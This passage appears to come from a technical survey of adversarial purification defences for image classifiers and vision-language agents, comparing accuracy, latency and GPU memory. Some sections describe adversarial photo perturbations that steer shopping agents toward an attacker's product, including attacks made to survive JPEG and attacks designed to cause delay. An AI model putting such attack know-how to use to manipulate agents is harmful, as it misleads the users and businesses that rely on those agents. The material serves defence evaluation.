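Many diffusion models work on images of 256 by 256 pixels, and DC's official pipeline shrinks every input to that size. This may do little harm to a classifier that looks for one large object, but it leaves each 176-pixel-wide photo on a shop page only about 47 pixels wide and can make small text unreadable. With this resizing, DC-4 lowered the TextVQA score on clean images by 35.7 points (interval 29.5 to 42.0), and by 58.8 points on the second model. AgenticPure avoids the problem by cleaning overlapping tiles at full resolution and blending them, which reduced DC-4's drop on clean images to 4.0 points.

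That 4.0 also depends on the readout, the rule that turns several random cleanings into one decision. For DC-4 on TextVQA, the agent answered the question for 20 cleaned copies of the image and gave the most common answer. The study also scored four cleanings separately and averaged their scores, which estimates the score of a system that cleans each image once. By that measure, cleaning lowered the score on unattacked images by 10.8 points.

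The reported time of 1.41 seconds is for one cleaning on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A vote over 20 takes about 28 seconds if the cleanings run in sequence:

| Cleaner on TextVQA | Cleanings per answer | Clean cost (points) | Cleaning time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 1 | 10.8 | 1.4 s |
| DC-4 | 20 | 4.0 | 28 s |
| DC with 200 calls | 1 | 11.4 | 64 s |

The 4.0-point loss on clean images and the 1.41-second cleaning time come from different setups, so a user can't have both without enough hardware to run the cleanings in parallel. The vote also requires 20 answers from the vision-language model, and these times don't include generating them.

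At equal readouts, the fast and slow versions of DC lost almost the same amount of accuracy on clean images, with a difference of 0.6 points (interval −1.5 to 2.6). The slow version's 196 extra network calls therefore produced no measurable gain in accuracy.

On shop pages, the readout for DC-4 averages the model's scores for each product over four cleanings and picks the product with the highest average. Each cleaning takes 1.05 seconds, which adds 4.2 seconds to a decision. The 200-call version takes 45.57 seconds per cleaning, or about three minutes per decision. SSNI votes over ten cleanings of 12.35 seconds each, which takes about two minutes. Seip and Hein dismissed diffusion cleaners as far too slow for agents, which must wait at every step of a task. They are clearly right about the two slower methods, but 4.2 seconds may be acceptable before a purchase.

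Fu and colleagues report that a single cleaning takes 1.1 seconds per image with DiffCAP and 2.3 with DiffPure. AgenticPure ran DiffCAP with a faster sampler, which took 0.57 seconds per cleaning on shop pages, but its vote over eight cleanings brings the total to 4.6 seconds.

### Attacks that account for JPEG

Seip and Hein tested JPEG compression at quality 75 against PRAC with a budget of 8/255. They then repeated the attack with a smooth approximation of JPEG in the optimisation and tested the new photos under real JPEG. The table shows how often four agents chose the attacker's product.

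| Agent's model | Unaltered photo | Attack, no JPEG | Same attack, after JPEG | Attack made through JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 19.5% | 93.3% | 21.6% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.6V | 21.9% | 82.5% | 22.2% | 32.4% |
| Kimi-VL | 20.2% | 97.7% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| EvoCUA | 21.6% | 75.4% | 27.5% | 45.1% |

JPEG looks like an almost complete defence against the original attack, because three of the four agents chose the product about as often as they did when its image was unaltered. Including JPEG in the attack restored much of its success on Qwen3-VL and less on the others. The last column is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Seip and Hein did not measure how much the filter reduces performance on clean images, but they warn that compression may harm tasks that involve reading.

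An attacker can prepare for a filter without knowing exactly which one will be used. In AgenticPure, PRAC's JPEG and blur filters kept 95.0% to 96.7% of shop choices correct against PRAC, but only 28.3% to 31.7% against perturbations built to survive web processing. Those perturbations were also eight times larger, which accounts for some of the gap.

A test on TextVQA held the perturbation budget at 8/255 and changed only the range of compression the attacker prepared for. With JPEG compression at quality 20, accuracy was 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities of 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 reduced accuracy to 57.1%. Accuracy under strong compression can therefore be high simply because the attacker expected weaker compression.

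### Which attacks DiffCAP has faced

Most of DiffCAP's results come from grey-box attacks, in which Fu and colleagues ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size, against the undefended model. They also ran a 50-step adaptive attack at 8/255 on 100 images per data set, using BPDA with the identity as the replacement gradient. One version of this attack averaged over three cleanings. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 with DiffCAP scored 25.1% on clean images, 24.3% under BPDA and 21.7% under BPDA with averaging.

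These small drops are weak evidence of robustness. Lee and Kim's tests showed that BPDA with the identity barely works against DiffPure either. The grey-box attack left TextVQA accuracy at 22.7%, and BPDA without averaging was no more effective, even though it takes the cleaner into account. Averaging over cleanings should help the attacker, but the model scored higher with it in four of the eight combinations of model and data set. With only 100 images, some of these reversals may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the attack found a useful gradient through the cleaner.

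AgenticPure attacked DiffCAP with exact gradients on 20 shop pages. Accuracy fell from 25.0% to 10.0%, with an interval of 0 to 25%. The perturbation budget was 64/255, far above 16/255, the largest in DiffCAP's own tests, and DiffCAP had already failed against the attacker unaware of the defence. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DiffCAP would hold up against a small perturbation made with exact gradients.

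### The adaptive attack in AgenticPure

The adaptive attacker in AgenticPure optimises the photo through the defence, on the same page used for the test. Each attack starts from the grey-box perturbation and runs for 60 steps. For the diffusion cleaners, the gradient passes through the tile blending and every network call, with checkpointing. Each step averages over two random cleanings. The attacker makes one ordinary and one smooth perturbation. The evaluator tests these and the grey-box perturbation with fresh noise and takes the worst result.

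| Defence | Pages | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker | 95% interval, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4 | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0 to 70.0 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8 to 90.0 |
| Diffusion at a fixed noise level of 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3 to 63.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% | 1.7 to 16.7 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 60 | 39.6% | 12.1% | 5.0 to 20.0 |
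| SSNI | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 10.0 to 50.0 |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0 to 25.0 |

DC-4 scores 87.5% against the unaware attacker, based on the worst of eight perturbations per page. The 85.0% given earlier is based on only three of those eight. The larger set of attacks should give the lower figure, so the difference is probably due to random variation between cleanings.

The adaptive attack lowered DC-4's score by 30 points, but DC-4 still did far better than JPEG or added noise. The study included two checks of whether the attack was strong enough.

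The first check continued the attack on 20 pages to 180 steps and added a restart with a different algorithm. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points for DC-4 (interval 0 to 7.5) and by 15.0 points for the fixed noise level (2.5 to 30.0), so the attack on the fixed noise level had clearly not finished after 60 steps. Before the extra steps, DC-4 had scored 97.5% on these 20 pages, compared with 57.5% on all 60 pages, so the attack had probably mostly failed on these 20. If so, the 15-point fall, which equals three pages, would lower the fixed noise level's overall accuracy from 50.8% to about 46%.

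The second check varied the budget on ten pages. DC-4's accuracy was 70% at 8/255 and 16/255, 75% at 24/255 and 30% at 128/255. The drop at the largest budget shows that the gradients carry some information. The flat results at smaller budgets could mean that the attack was weak there, but ten pages are too few to tell.

Using eight cleanings per step instead of two made little difference to either cleaner, which is some evidence that the attack averaged over enough noise. But neither check covered the version of DC-4 with more noise, which has the highest accuracy under adaptive attack in the table, at 80.8%. The extra noise may be masking the perturbation, or it may be making the gradient harder to follow. This version also lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points, a different drop from that of JPEG at quality 60, so its lead over JPEG is not a like-for-like comparison.

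The adaptive attacker has an unrealistic advantage in knowing the page in advance. A real seller doesn't know which other products will appear or where the altered photo will be, and PRAC has to work for all positions and many combinations of competing products. A perturbation that also had to beat a diffusion cleaner under those conditions would probably succeed less often than one made for a single known page.

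## Measuring the time a defence adds

Latency is the time from receiving an input to returning its answer, and throughput is the number of inputs a system handles per second. Processing many images together usually raises throughput, but every image must wait for the whole batch to finish. A cleaner can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Added time and slowdown ratio

Let $L_0$ be the latency of the undefended model and $L_1$ the latency with the defence switched on. The cost of the defence can be written as a difference or as a ratio:

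$$\text{added time} = L_1 - L_0, \qquad \text{slowdown ratio} = \frac{L_1}{L_0}.$$

The ratio is not very informative by itself when the undefended model is very fast. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured 0.005 seconds for an adversarially trained classifier on one ImageNet image and 5.11 seconds for diffusion cleaning. The table combines these times with invented times for a filter (0.005 seconds) and a vision-language model (5 seconds to answer).

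| Undefended model | Defence | Added time | Slowdown ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 0.005 s | Light filter | 0.005 s | 2 |
| Classifier, 0.005 s | Diffusion cleaner | 5.11 s | about 1,000 |
| Vision-language model, 5 s | Diffusion cleaner | 5.11 s | 2 |

The first and last rows have the same ratio, but users would notice only the last row's delay. The ratio also rises when developers speed up the classifier, even though users get their answers slightly sooner. Halving the classifier's time to 0.0025 seconds doubles the diffusion cleaner's ratio to about 2,000.

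Rounding also makes the ratio less reliable. A time reported as 0.005 seconds could be anything from 0.0045 to 0.0055, so the ratio in the second row could be anywhere from 930 to 1,140, though the added time hardly changes.

An operator who pays for GPUs may care more about total GPU time. The classifier can process a day's load of a million images in less than an hour and a half on one GPU. Cleaning them one at a time, at 5.11 seconds each, would keep 59 GPUs busy all day, though batching would reduce that number.

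### A timing procedure

The following procedure works for any cleaner:

1. Fix the batch size, image resolution and numerical precision, and load the cleaner and the classifier onto the GPU.
2. Run the whole system several times and discard the results. The first runs include one-off work, such as reserving memory and choosing GPU routines.
3. Wait until the GPU has finished all earlier work, then read the clock.
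4. Process one batch, wait for the GPU to finish again, and read the clock a second time.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times with different images.
6. Time the undefended model in the same way, on the same images and the same machine.
7. Report the median and the 90th and 99th percentiles for both systems, along with the difference between the medians.

When timing a defence, the step people most easily forget is waiting for the GPU to finish. In PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, a command to the GPU normally joins a queue, and the program moves on before the GPU has carried it out. A timer stopped at that point may record only the time taken to queue the work. The PyTorch documentation warns that such timings are inaccurate. The command `torch.cuda.synchronize()` makes the program wait for the GPU.

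High percentiles show how long the slow runs take, which the median does not. Estimating them takes more runs than estimating the median, because with 100 runs the 99th percentile depends on the slowest one or two. Even if a cleaner takes 5 seconds per run, 300 runs take only 25 minutes.

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark for the speed of machine-learning systems, measures latency and throughput in separate scenarios. In the single-stream scenario, each input arrives when the previous one is finished, and the benchmark reports the 90th-percentile latency. This resembles an agent that cleans one screenshot before each action. In the offline scenario, all the inputs are available at the start, and the benchmark reports throughput. This resembles a company that cleans a stored collection overnight.

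A published time is hard to interpret without the GPU model, precision, batch size, resolution and number of denoising steps. Resolution is easy to overlook. Lin and colleagues' cleaner enlarges every image to 256 by 256 pixels, so it takes almost as long on a tiny CIFAR-10 image (12.39 seconds) as on an ImageNet photograph (14.10 seconds). The diffusion cleaner in the same test processed CIFAR-10 images at their original size and took 1.49 seconds. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 times therefore reflects a difference in resolution as well as in method.

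Papers should also state whether the time includes the classifier. Leaving it out makes almost no difference when a diffusion cleaner is used with an ordinary classifier, because the classifier accounts for about 0.1% of the total in the figures above. It matters much more if the defence takes a vote across several cleaned copies of an image, because the classifier then runs once for every copy.

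### One copy or 128 at a time

Kassis and colleagues measured how long an A100 took to clean one CIFAR-10 image when they made 1, 10 or 128 copies of it and cleaned them together. The times don't include running the classifier. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Copies | Time for the batch | Time per copy | Copies per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.29 s | 5.29 s | 0.19 |
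| 10 | 6.54 s | 0.65 s | 1.5 |
| 128 | 26.53 s | 0.21 s | 4.8 |

The same defence can thus be reported as taking 5.29 seconds or 0.21 seconds, a 25-fold difference. The first figure is the latency for a single submitted image, while the second describes throughput. No image is actually returned in 0.21 seconds.

Most of the time taken to process a single copy seems to be fixed overhead. Going from 1 copy to 10 adds about 0.14 seconds per extra copy, and going from 10 to 128 adds about 0.17. A single small image probably leaves most of the GPU idle, but the program still has to start every operation of every denoising step in turn.

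A defence that votes over several cleaned copies of an image should be timed on the whole batch. A vote over 10 copies takes 6.54 seconds, only 24% longer than a single cleaning, and a vote over 128 takes 26.53 seconds. Voting also changes accuracy under attack, as described above, so the reported time and accuracy should use the same number of copies.

A service that combines images from different users must also count the time spent waiting for a batch to fill. If two images arrive per second, the first image in a batch of 128 waits about 63 seconds for the last one and then 27 seconds for the cleaning, or 90 seconds in all. A smaller batch shortens the delay but also lowers the number of images cleaned per second. A batch of 10 fills in 4.5 seconds and takes 6.54 seconds to clean, but it handles only 1.5 images per second, too few for this traffic. The operator would need a somewhat larger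 batch or a second GPU.

Batching helps less with larger images. At ImageNet resolution, Kassis and colleagues measured about 7 seconds for one copy and 25 seconds for eight, or about 3.1 seconds per copy. Their GPU could hold at most eight copies, so a vote over 16 copies would need two batches and take about 50 seconds.

### Published times for DiffPure

Papers report very different times for cleaning one ImageNet image with diffusion. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) timed DiffPure at three noise settings to compare it with their own much lighter filter. In *DBLP*, Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) also timed DiffPure, to compare it with a fast diffusion cleaner. The table converts Guesmi and Shafique's noise settings into steps using DiffPure's standard step size of 0.001. A dash means the paper doesn't give that detail with the timing.

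| Timed by | GPU | Denoising steps | Time | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | H100 | 100 | 4.13 s | 41 ms |
| Lin and colleagues | RTX A5000 | – | 5.11 s | – |
| Kassis and colleagues | A100 | 150 or 45 | about 7 s | 47 or 156 ms |
| Guesmi and Shafique | – | 50 | 5.52 s | 110 ms |
| Guesmi and Shafique | – | 100 | 11.06 s | 111 ms |
| Guesmi and Shafique | – | 150 | 17.07 s | 114 ms |
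| Huang and colleagues | – | – | about 53 s | – |

Kassis and colleagues tested two cleaners, DiffPure and GDMP, but don't say which one they timed. At their ImageNet settings, DiffPure takes 150 steps and GDMP takes 45.

The times differ partly because the papers used different numbers of steps. Guesmi and Shafique's times grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, and their 17.07 seconds is for the 150 steps that Nie and colleagues used on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues timed only 100 steps. At 41 milliseconds per step, 150 steps would have taken them about 6.2 seconds, close to the 7 seconds on the A100 if that figure is for DiffPure.

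The rest must come from hardware, software or other settings. At 100 steps, Guesmi and Shafique's time is still 2.7 times that of Nguyen and colleagues, whose H100 is one of the faster GPUs. But a faster GPU doesn't guarantee a shorter time. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues measured 1.49 seconds on an RTX A5000, a workstation card, while Kassis and colleagues measured 5.29 seconds on the more powerful A100. Software or the choice of cleaner must explain the difference.

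The 53 seconds reported in *DBLP* is the hardest figure to explain. At the speed Nguyen and colleagues measured, that is enough time for nearly 1,300 denoising steps, more than the 1,000 it takes to generate a picture from pure noise. The test may have used a much slower GPU or an inefficient program.

These differences can change how fast a new method seems. A cleaner that takes 1 second is 4 times as fast as DiffPure by one published figure and 53 times as fast by another. Developers should therefore time the older method on their own machine, check the result against published times per step, and explain any large difference.

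### Fast cleaners and the attacks they faced

Nguyen and colleagues report that NADD cleans an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds on an H100, which they describe as a 47-fold improvement over a cleaner by Lee and Kim. That cleaner processes each image eight times, for 620 steps in total, and takes 46.98 seconds. The ratio of the two times is actually 43.5, and the figure of 47 seems to come from rounding NADD's time down to one second. NADD is 3.8 times as fast as DiffPure on the same GPU.

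NADD is faster mainly because it uses a newer type of diffusion model that needs only 29 steps. The short chain also let Nguyen and colleagues backpropagate through the whole cleaner when attacking it. They used AutoAttack, PGD averaged over 20 cleanings, and BPDA. On ImageNet at 4/255, they report 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for the eight-run cleaner.

That comparison may not be fair, because Nguyen and colleagues list the 42.2% as an AutoAttack result, whereas Huang and colleagues list the same figure, with the same clean accuracy, under PGD with averaged gradients. The choice of attack matters a great deal for NADD, which, with one of the classifiers on CIFAR-10, scored 71.1% under AutoAttack and 59.5% under PGD. The evidence that NADD is faster is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

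DBLP is faster still, at about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet image. It uses a latent consistency model, a diffusion model retrained to produce an image in very few steps while working on a compressed version of it. Huang and colleagues trained the model to turn images attacked with PGD into clean ones. They also give it a map of the image's edges to help it preserve detail.

Huang and colleagues tested DBLP with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

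| Attack | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 4/255 | 75.6% |
| AutoAttack | 4/255 | 74.8% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 8/255 | 74.2% |
| Diff-PGD, 10 steps | 8/255 | 63.0% |

Diff-PGD is an attack that itself uses a diffusion model. Accuracy on unattacked images was about 78%, so the PGD attacks and AutoAttack had very little effect. Doubling both the budget and the number of PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. Such a small drop is a warning sign, and would be expected from attacks on the classifier alone. Without results from an attack that clearly runs through the cleaner, the table's figures are best read as defence success rates.

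Fast cleaners should be easier to test properly than slow ones, because a shorter chain of steps reduces the memory and time an attack needs. Reducing cleaning to 0.2 seconds also removes the main practical reason for leaving out a full adaptive attack.

### Counting network calls and operations

One way round the differences between machines is to count calls to the diffusion network. The count is the same on every GPU, anyone can check it from the code, and for a single cleaner it predicts running time well, as Guesmi and Shafique's three timings show. It works less well for comparing different cleaners. Nguyen and colleagues timed four configurations on the same H100:

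| Cleaner | Steps | Time | Steps relative to DiffPure | Time relative to DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 29 | 1.08 s | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| DiffPure | 100 | 4.13 s | 1 | 1 |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 200 | 15.88 s | 2 | 3.8 |
| Lee and Kim, eight runs | 620 | 46.98 s | 6.2 | 11.4 |

The defences rank in the same order by steps and by time, but each step of Lee and Kim's cleaner takes almost twice as long as a step of DiffPure. Some methods for solving the denoising equation also call the network twice per step to improve accuracy. NADD's design allows one or two calls per step, so its 29 steps could take up to 58 calls.

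Counting network calls also leaves out all other work. DBLP, for example, has to compress the image, find its edges and expand the result. The cleaner proposed by Lin and colleagues makes no calls to a trained network. It builds a compact mathematical description of each image from scratch, starting with a coarse version and adding detail through repeated optimisation. It would rank first by network calls, although it took 14.10 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 5.11 for the diffusion cleaner.

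Counting arithmetic operations would fix that problem, because it covers every kind of computation, but the count doesn't reflect how much of the work a GPU can do at once. Cleaning 128 copies takes about 128 times as many operations as cleaning one, but took only 5 times as long in Kassis and colleagues' test.

Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) make this objection to efficiency measures in general in *The Efficiency Misnomer*. They show that models can rank differently by number of operations, number of parameters and speed, so reporting only one of these can be misleading. Counts are still worth reporting beside measured times, because they let readers estimate the time on other hardware and spot timings that look wrong, such as the 53 seconds for DiffPure.

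### When running time depends on the image

DiffPure performs the same number of steps on every image, so an attack doesn't change how long it takes. With other cleaners, the amount of work depends on the image. DiffCAP keeps adding noise until two successive summaries of the image are nearly the same. If an attack makes the summary less stable, DiffCAP will add more noise and may need more steps to remove it. Timing such a cleaner only on clean images could understate its latency under attack.

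Certified defences can have the same weakness. ProxC averages 829 network calls per image when it uses full smoothing only for images that fail its quick check. An attacker who makes every image fail would raise the average to about 2,000, even without changing any labels.

Defences that stop voting once the result is clear are also vulnerable to slowdowns, because the number of copies needed to tell a majority from a tie grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. In the smoothing example above, the top label's share falls from 90% to 61%, which cuts its margin over 50% from 40 points to 11. The system would then need roughly 13 times as many copies to reach the same confidence.

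Attackers may also make delay their goal. In *A Panda? No, It's a Sloth* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues attacked classifiers that save time by stopping early on images that seem easy to classify. Their perturbations kept the networks computing and removed most of the time saved. The same approach should work against a cleaner with a stopping rule, because the attacker can search for a perturbation that delays the stop instead of one that changes the label.

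A cleaner with a variable running time needs to be timed on three sets of images: clean ones, ones attacked to cause errors, and ones attacked to cause delay. The high percentiles of running time matter most, since a few very slow images can delay everyone else in a shared queue. Developers can limit the delay by capping the number of steps, but they then have to measure accuracy on the images that reach the cap, because an attacker could deliberately push images to it.

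## Measuring the GPU memory a defence uses

A cleaner has to fit in the GPU's memory, usually alongside the model it protects. Papers that report memory use tend to give a single number in gigabytes, but that number can vary several-fold depending on what the researchers counted and which tool they used.

### What fills the memory

A running network needs memory for its weights, its activations and its workspace, which is scratch space for the GPU's calculations. PyTorch also holds some memory in reserve, and every program that uses an NVIDIA GPU needs a CUDA context, a block of memory for the driver's own data.

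The memory needed for a network's weights is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes per weight. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, which take 0.10 GB in 32-bit precision and 0.05 GB in 16-bit. Diffusion networks are much larger. Yang and colleagues give a figure of 2 GB for one that cleans 256-by-256-pixel images.

Activations usually dominate at large batch sizes:

| Component | Larger batch | Higher resolution | 16-bit instead of 32-bit |
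|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No change | No change | Half |
| Activations | In proportion | In proportion to pixels, or faster | Half |
| Workspace | Usually grows | Usually grows | Varies |
| PyTorch's reserve | Grows with peak use | Grows with peak use | Usually shrinks |
| CUDA context | No change | No change | No change |

Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the memory needed for most activations. Attention layers, which compare every position with every other, can need sixteen times as much memory unless the software computes the comparisons in pieces.

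Some lower-precision modes don't save memory. PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* describes one, TF32, which rounds the inputs to a calculation. In its example on an A100, TF32 made matrix multiplication about seven times as fast, but the data took up the same space because it was still stored in 32 bits. Papers should therefore state the precision in which data is stored.

The reserve exists because requesting memory from the driver is slow. PyTorch requests blocks, allocates pieces of them to the program, and keeps the blocks when the program no longer needs them, so the size of the reserve depends partly on what the program did earlier. PyTorch also rounds requests up, by default to a multiple of 512 bytes (zdevito, 2022, *A guide to PyTorch’s CUDA Caching Allocator*).

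### Four numbers called "GPU usage"

Papers may use "GPU usage" for any of four numbers:

| Number | Tool | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Peak allocated memory | `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` | The most memory that PyTorch's data occupied at once |
| Peak reserved memory | `torch.cuda.max_memory_reserved()` | The most memory that PyTorch held, including unused blocks |
| Process total | `nvidia-smi` | All the GPU memory that the program holds at the time of the reading |
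| Utilisation | `torch.cuda.utilization()` or `nvidia-smi` | The share of time in which the GPU was running something |

According to PyTorch's *torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated*, the first counter runs from the start of the program unless the user resets it with `reset_peak_memory_stats()`. It is important to reset it after the warm-up runs because the first run can need far more workspace than later ones. Lyceum's *memory profiling pytorch*, a vendor's guide, says this workspace can reach gigabytes when PyTorch tries several routines to find the fastest.

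The reserved counter works the same way, except that with the optional memory manager `cudaMallocAsync`, it adds two peaks that may have occurred at different moments. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.memory.max_memory_reserved* therefore describes the result as an upper bound.

The third number comes from `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's GPU monitoring program. This number includes the CUDA context and the code of GPU libraries, which PyTorch's counters exclude. According to an answer in the forum thread *PyTorch's `torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated()` showing different results from `nvidia-smi`?*, the libraries often take up hundreds of megabytes.

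Each `nvidia-smi` reading shows memory use at one moment, and the tool's process monitor takes at most one reading per second, so it can miss a short peak. PyTorch makes this less likely because it keeps memory blocks after use, and later readings include those blocks unless the program has released them.

Utilisation is the percentage of a short period, between a sixth of a second and one second, in which at least one GPU routine was running, so it doesn't show how much memory a defence uses. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t Struct Reference* (2025) defines even "memory utilisation" as a share of time, the time spent reading or writing memory. An idle cleaner can hold 7 GB of memory at 0% utilisation, and a tiny filter that runs constantly can show nearly 100%.

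Peak allocated memory is the best number for comparing defences, because it depends least on what PyTorch keeps in reserve. Papers should report it with the batch size, resolution, stored precision and GPU model. An operator checking whether a defence will fit on a card also needs the total GPU memory the process uses. Some programs count a gigabyte as $10^9$ bytes and others as $2^{30}$, which is 7% more, so the unit matters slightly too.

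### Added memory and total memory

Added memory is the peak with the defence switched on minus the peak without it. It can be much smaller than the cleaner's own peak. Let $W_T$ and $W_f$ be the memory for the weights of the cleaner and the protected model, and let $A_T$ and $A_f$ be the most that each needs for activations and workspace. If both stay on the GPU and run one after the other, the peaks without and with the cleaner are

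$$M_0 = W_f + A_f, \qquad M_1 = W_f + W_T + \max(A_f, A_T).$$

The added memory is therefore

$$M_1 - M_0 = W_T + \max(A_T - A_f,\,0).$$

The model can reuse the space that the cleaner's activations occupied. In the invented example below, the cleaner has 2 GB of weights and uses another 5 GB for activations and workspace, so it peaks at 7 GB by itself.

| Protected model | Without cleaner | With cleaner | Added |
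|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (0.1 GB weights, 0.1 GB activations) | 0.2 GB | 7.1 GB | 6.9 GB |
| Vision-language model (16 GB weights, 6 GB activations) | 22 GB | 24 GB | 2 GB |

The total still matters because the undefended vision-language model fits on a 24 GB card, but the defended one doesn't once the CUDA context is included. If the operator cleans one image while the model processes another, both sets of activations are in memory at once and the total rises to 29 GB.

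Readers can work out both numbers if a paper lists the protected model separately. *Keep It Real* does this for time, reporting 1.5 seconds for its compression cleaner to process 100 images and 0.5 seconds for the classifier. Cleaning therefore adds 1.5 seconds and makes the whole process take four times as long.

### The DRIFT comparison

Guesmi and Shafique report that DRIFT, their set of small filters, takes 0.4 milliseconds and 0.03 GB per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50. They report that DiffPure takes 5.52 to 17.07 seconds, as given earlier, and about 7.0 GB. They calculate that DRIFT uses about 233 times less memory.

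The 0.03 GB figure can't include the classifier in 32-bit precision, because ResNet-50's weights alone take 0.10 GB. It is also too small to be the total that `nvidia-smi` reports for a process, since a typical CUDA context takes 100 to 600 MB, according to Lyceum's guide.

The 30 megabytes reported for DRIFT would be reasonable for one filter alone, with some workspace or a small batch. DRIFT applies one of its four filters to each image. The filter expands the three colour channels to 16, reduces them to three again, and adds the result to the image. It has 883 weights, which take up less than 4 kilobytes. For one image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input, output and all intermediate results take up about 8 megabytes in 32-bit precision. Guesmi and Shafique don't state the GPU, batch size, precision or measuring tool in the main text or the appendix, so exactly what the figure covers remains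 uncertain.

Including the classifier changes the ratios much more than the differences. Adding 0.10 GB of weights to both defences gives 7.1 GB for DiffPure and 0.13 GB for DRIFT, which lowers the ratio from 233 to about 55. DRIFT's time of 0.4 milliseconds probably leaves out the classifier too. Adding 5 milliseconds for it, as in the timings by Lin and colleagues, reduces DRIFT's largest speed advantage from about 43,000-fold to about 3,200-fold. DiffPure still needs about 7 GB more than DRIFT and takes seconds longer per image.

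DiffPure's memory use stayed at about 7.0 GB while its running time tripled. One would expect this from ordinary cleaning, but not from an attack by plain backpropagation. Readers therefore can't infer memory use from running time, and the appendix table that Nguyen and colleagues give for NADD lists running time but not memory.

### The largest batch that fits

Operators may care more about how many images a card can process at once than about gigabytes. Kassis and colleagues found that the largest batches that fit on a 40 GB A100 were 128 copies of a CIFAR-10 image or 8 copies of an ImageNet image. That is at most about 0.3 GB per CIFAR-10 copy and 5 GB per ImageNet copy, including each copy's share of the weights.

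This measure reflects all memory use, including the reserve and the CUDA context, but it is coarse. Both batch sizes are powers of two, so Kassis and colleagues may have only tried doubling the batch. In that case, the card might have had room for up to 15 ImageNet copies.

The limits may also reflect the memory needed to attack the defence rather than to run it. Kassis and colleagues used the same 128 copies to compute attack gradients and to predict labels. On ImageNet, they timed one attack step on eight copies at about 75 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for cleaning alone. Both batches therefore fitted in GPU memory during a backward pass. Cleaning alone needs less memory, so a defender could probably fit more copies.

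That makes the 7.0 GB in the DRIFT comparison look high for one image. If DiffPure's network has 2 GB of weights, like the one Yang and colleagues describe, and the other 5 GB grew with the batch, eight copies would need 42 GB even without an attack. Much of the 7.0 GB is therefore probably fixed overhead or reserved memory, unless the two tests used different settings.

Developers can make the measure more useful by recording peak allocated memory $M$ at two batch sizes, $B_1$ and $B_2$. The memory per image $a$ and the fixed part $F$ are roughly

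$$a = \frac{M(B_2)-M(B_1)}{B_2-B_1}, \qquad F = M(B_1) - aB_1 .$$

Suppose a cleaner peaks at 3.2 GB with one image and 6.8 GB with four. Each image then uses 1.2 GB, on top of a fixed 2.0 GB. A 24 GB card with 0.5 GB used by the CUDA context should hold 17 images. The true limit may be lower, because workspace doesn't always grow in proportion and the reserved memory can contain gaps too small to use.

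A defence that votes over many cleaned copies can clean them in smaller groups, which lowers peak GPU memory but takes longer. The reported memory and time should therefore be measured with the same group size.

### Running, attacking and training

Attacking a cleaner can take many times as much memory as running one, as explained in the section on gradients. Yang and colleagues report that their 2 GB diffusion network needed up to 25 GB when they tracked gradients through just five denoising steps. They don't state the batch size or precision with this figure.

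Putting such numbers in one column can make a diffusion cleaner look much lighter or heavier than it is:

| Memory reported for a diffusion network | What it covers | Multiple of DRIFT's 0.03 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | Weights only (Yang and colleagues) | 67 |
| About 7.0 GB | Probably cleaning (Guesmi and Shafique) | 233 |
| Up to 25 GB | Backpropagation through five steps (Yang and colleagues) | 833 |

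Only the middle row is close to a like-for-like comparison. The memory measurements by Du and colleagues, described earlier, are also for attacks, so they don't show how much memory a defender needs. Kassis and colleagues call memory the bottleneck for diffusion cleaning when discussing how attackers compute gradients, so their claim doesn't show this either.

Developers can also mix the two by accident, because PyTorch by default keeps activations for a backward pass when a network's weights are trainable, even if the program never runs one. Wrapping the cleaner in `torch.no_grad()` prevents this. Developers can check by doubling the number of denoising steps, which should hardly change peak memory.

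Some cleaners, including Defense-GAN and energy-based ones, need gradients to run. They must keep the activations for a backward pass in GPU memory, although they can discard these after each step.

Training with the common optimiser Adam stores a gradient and two running averages alongside each weight, so a 32-bit ResNet-50 takes about 0.4 GB before any activations. An adversarially trained classifier needs this extra memory only during training.

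DRIFT's filters have so few weights that these extra copies take up little memory. But training the filters requires gradients through the whole classifier, because the method penalises filters whose gradients point in similar directions. Guesmi and Shafique compare all six pairs of the four filters, using five random test directions for each of two penalties. Training therefore has to hold activations from the classifier as well as the filters, and almost certainly needs far more than 0.03 GB. Guesmi and Shafique compare memory use only during inference, so a developer can't tell from their figures what hardware is needed to train filters for a new classifier.

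## Comparing defences by robustness and cost together

A slow defence is worth running only if it makes the model more robust than a faster option would. In 2022, Croce and colleagues checked this for nine published defences that do extra computation on every input. Seven of them clean the image, and two change how the network processes it. Cleaners have changed since then, but the study's way of comparing them still applies.

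### Nine defences from before 2022

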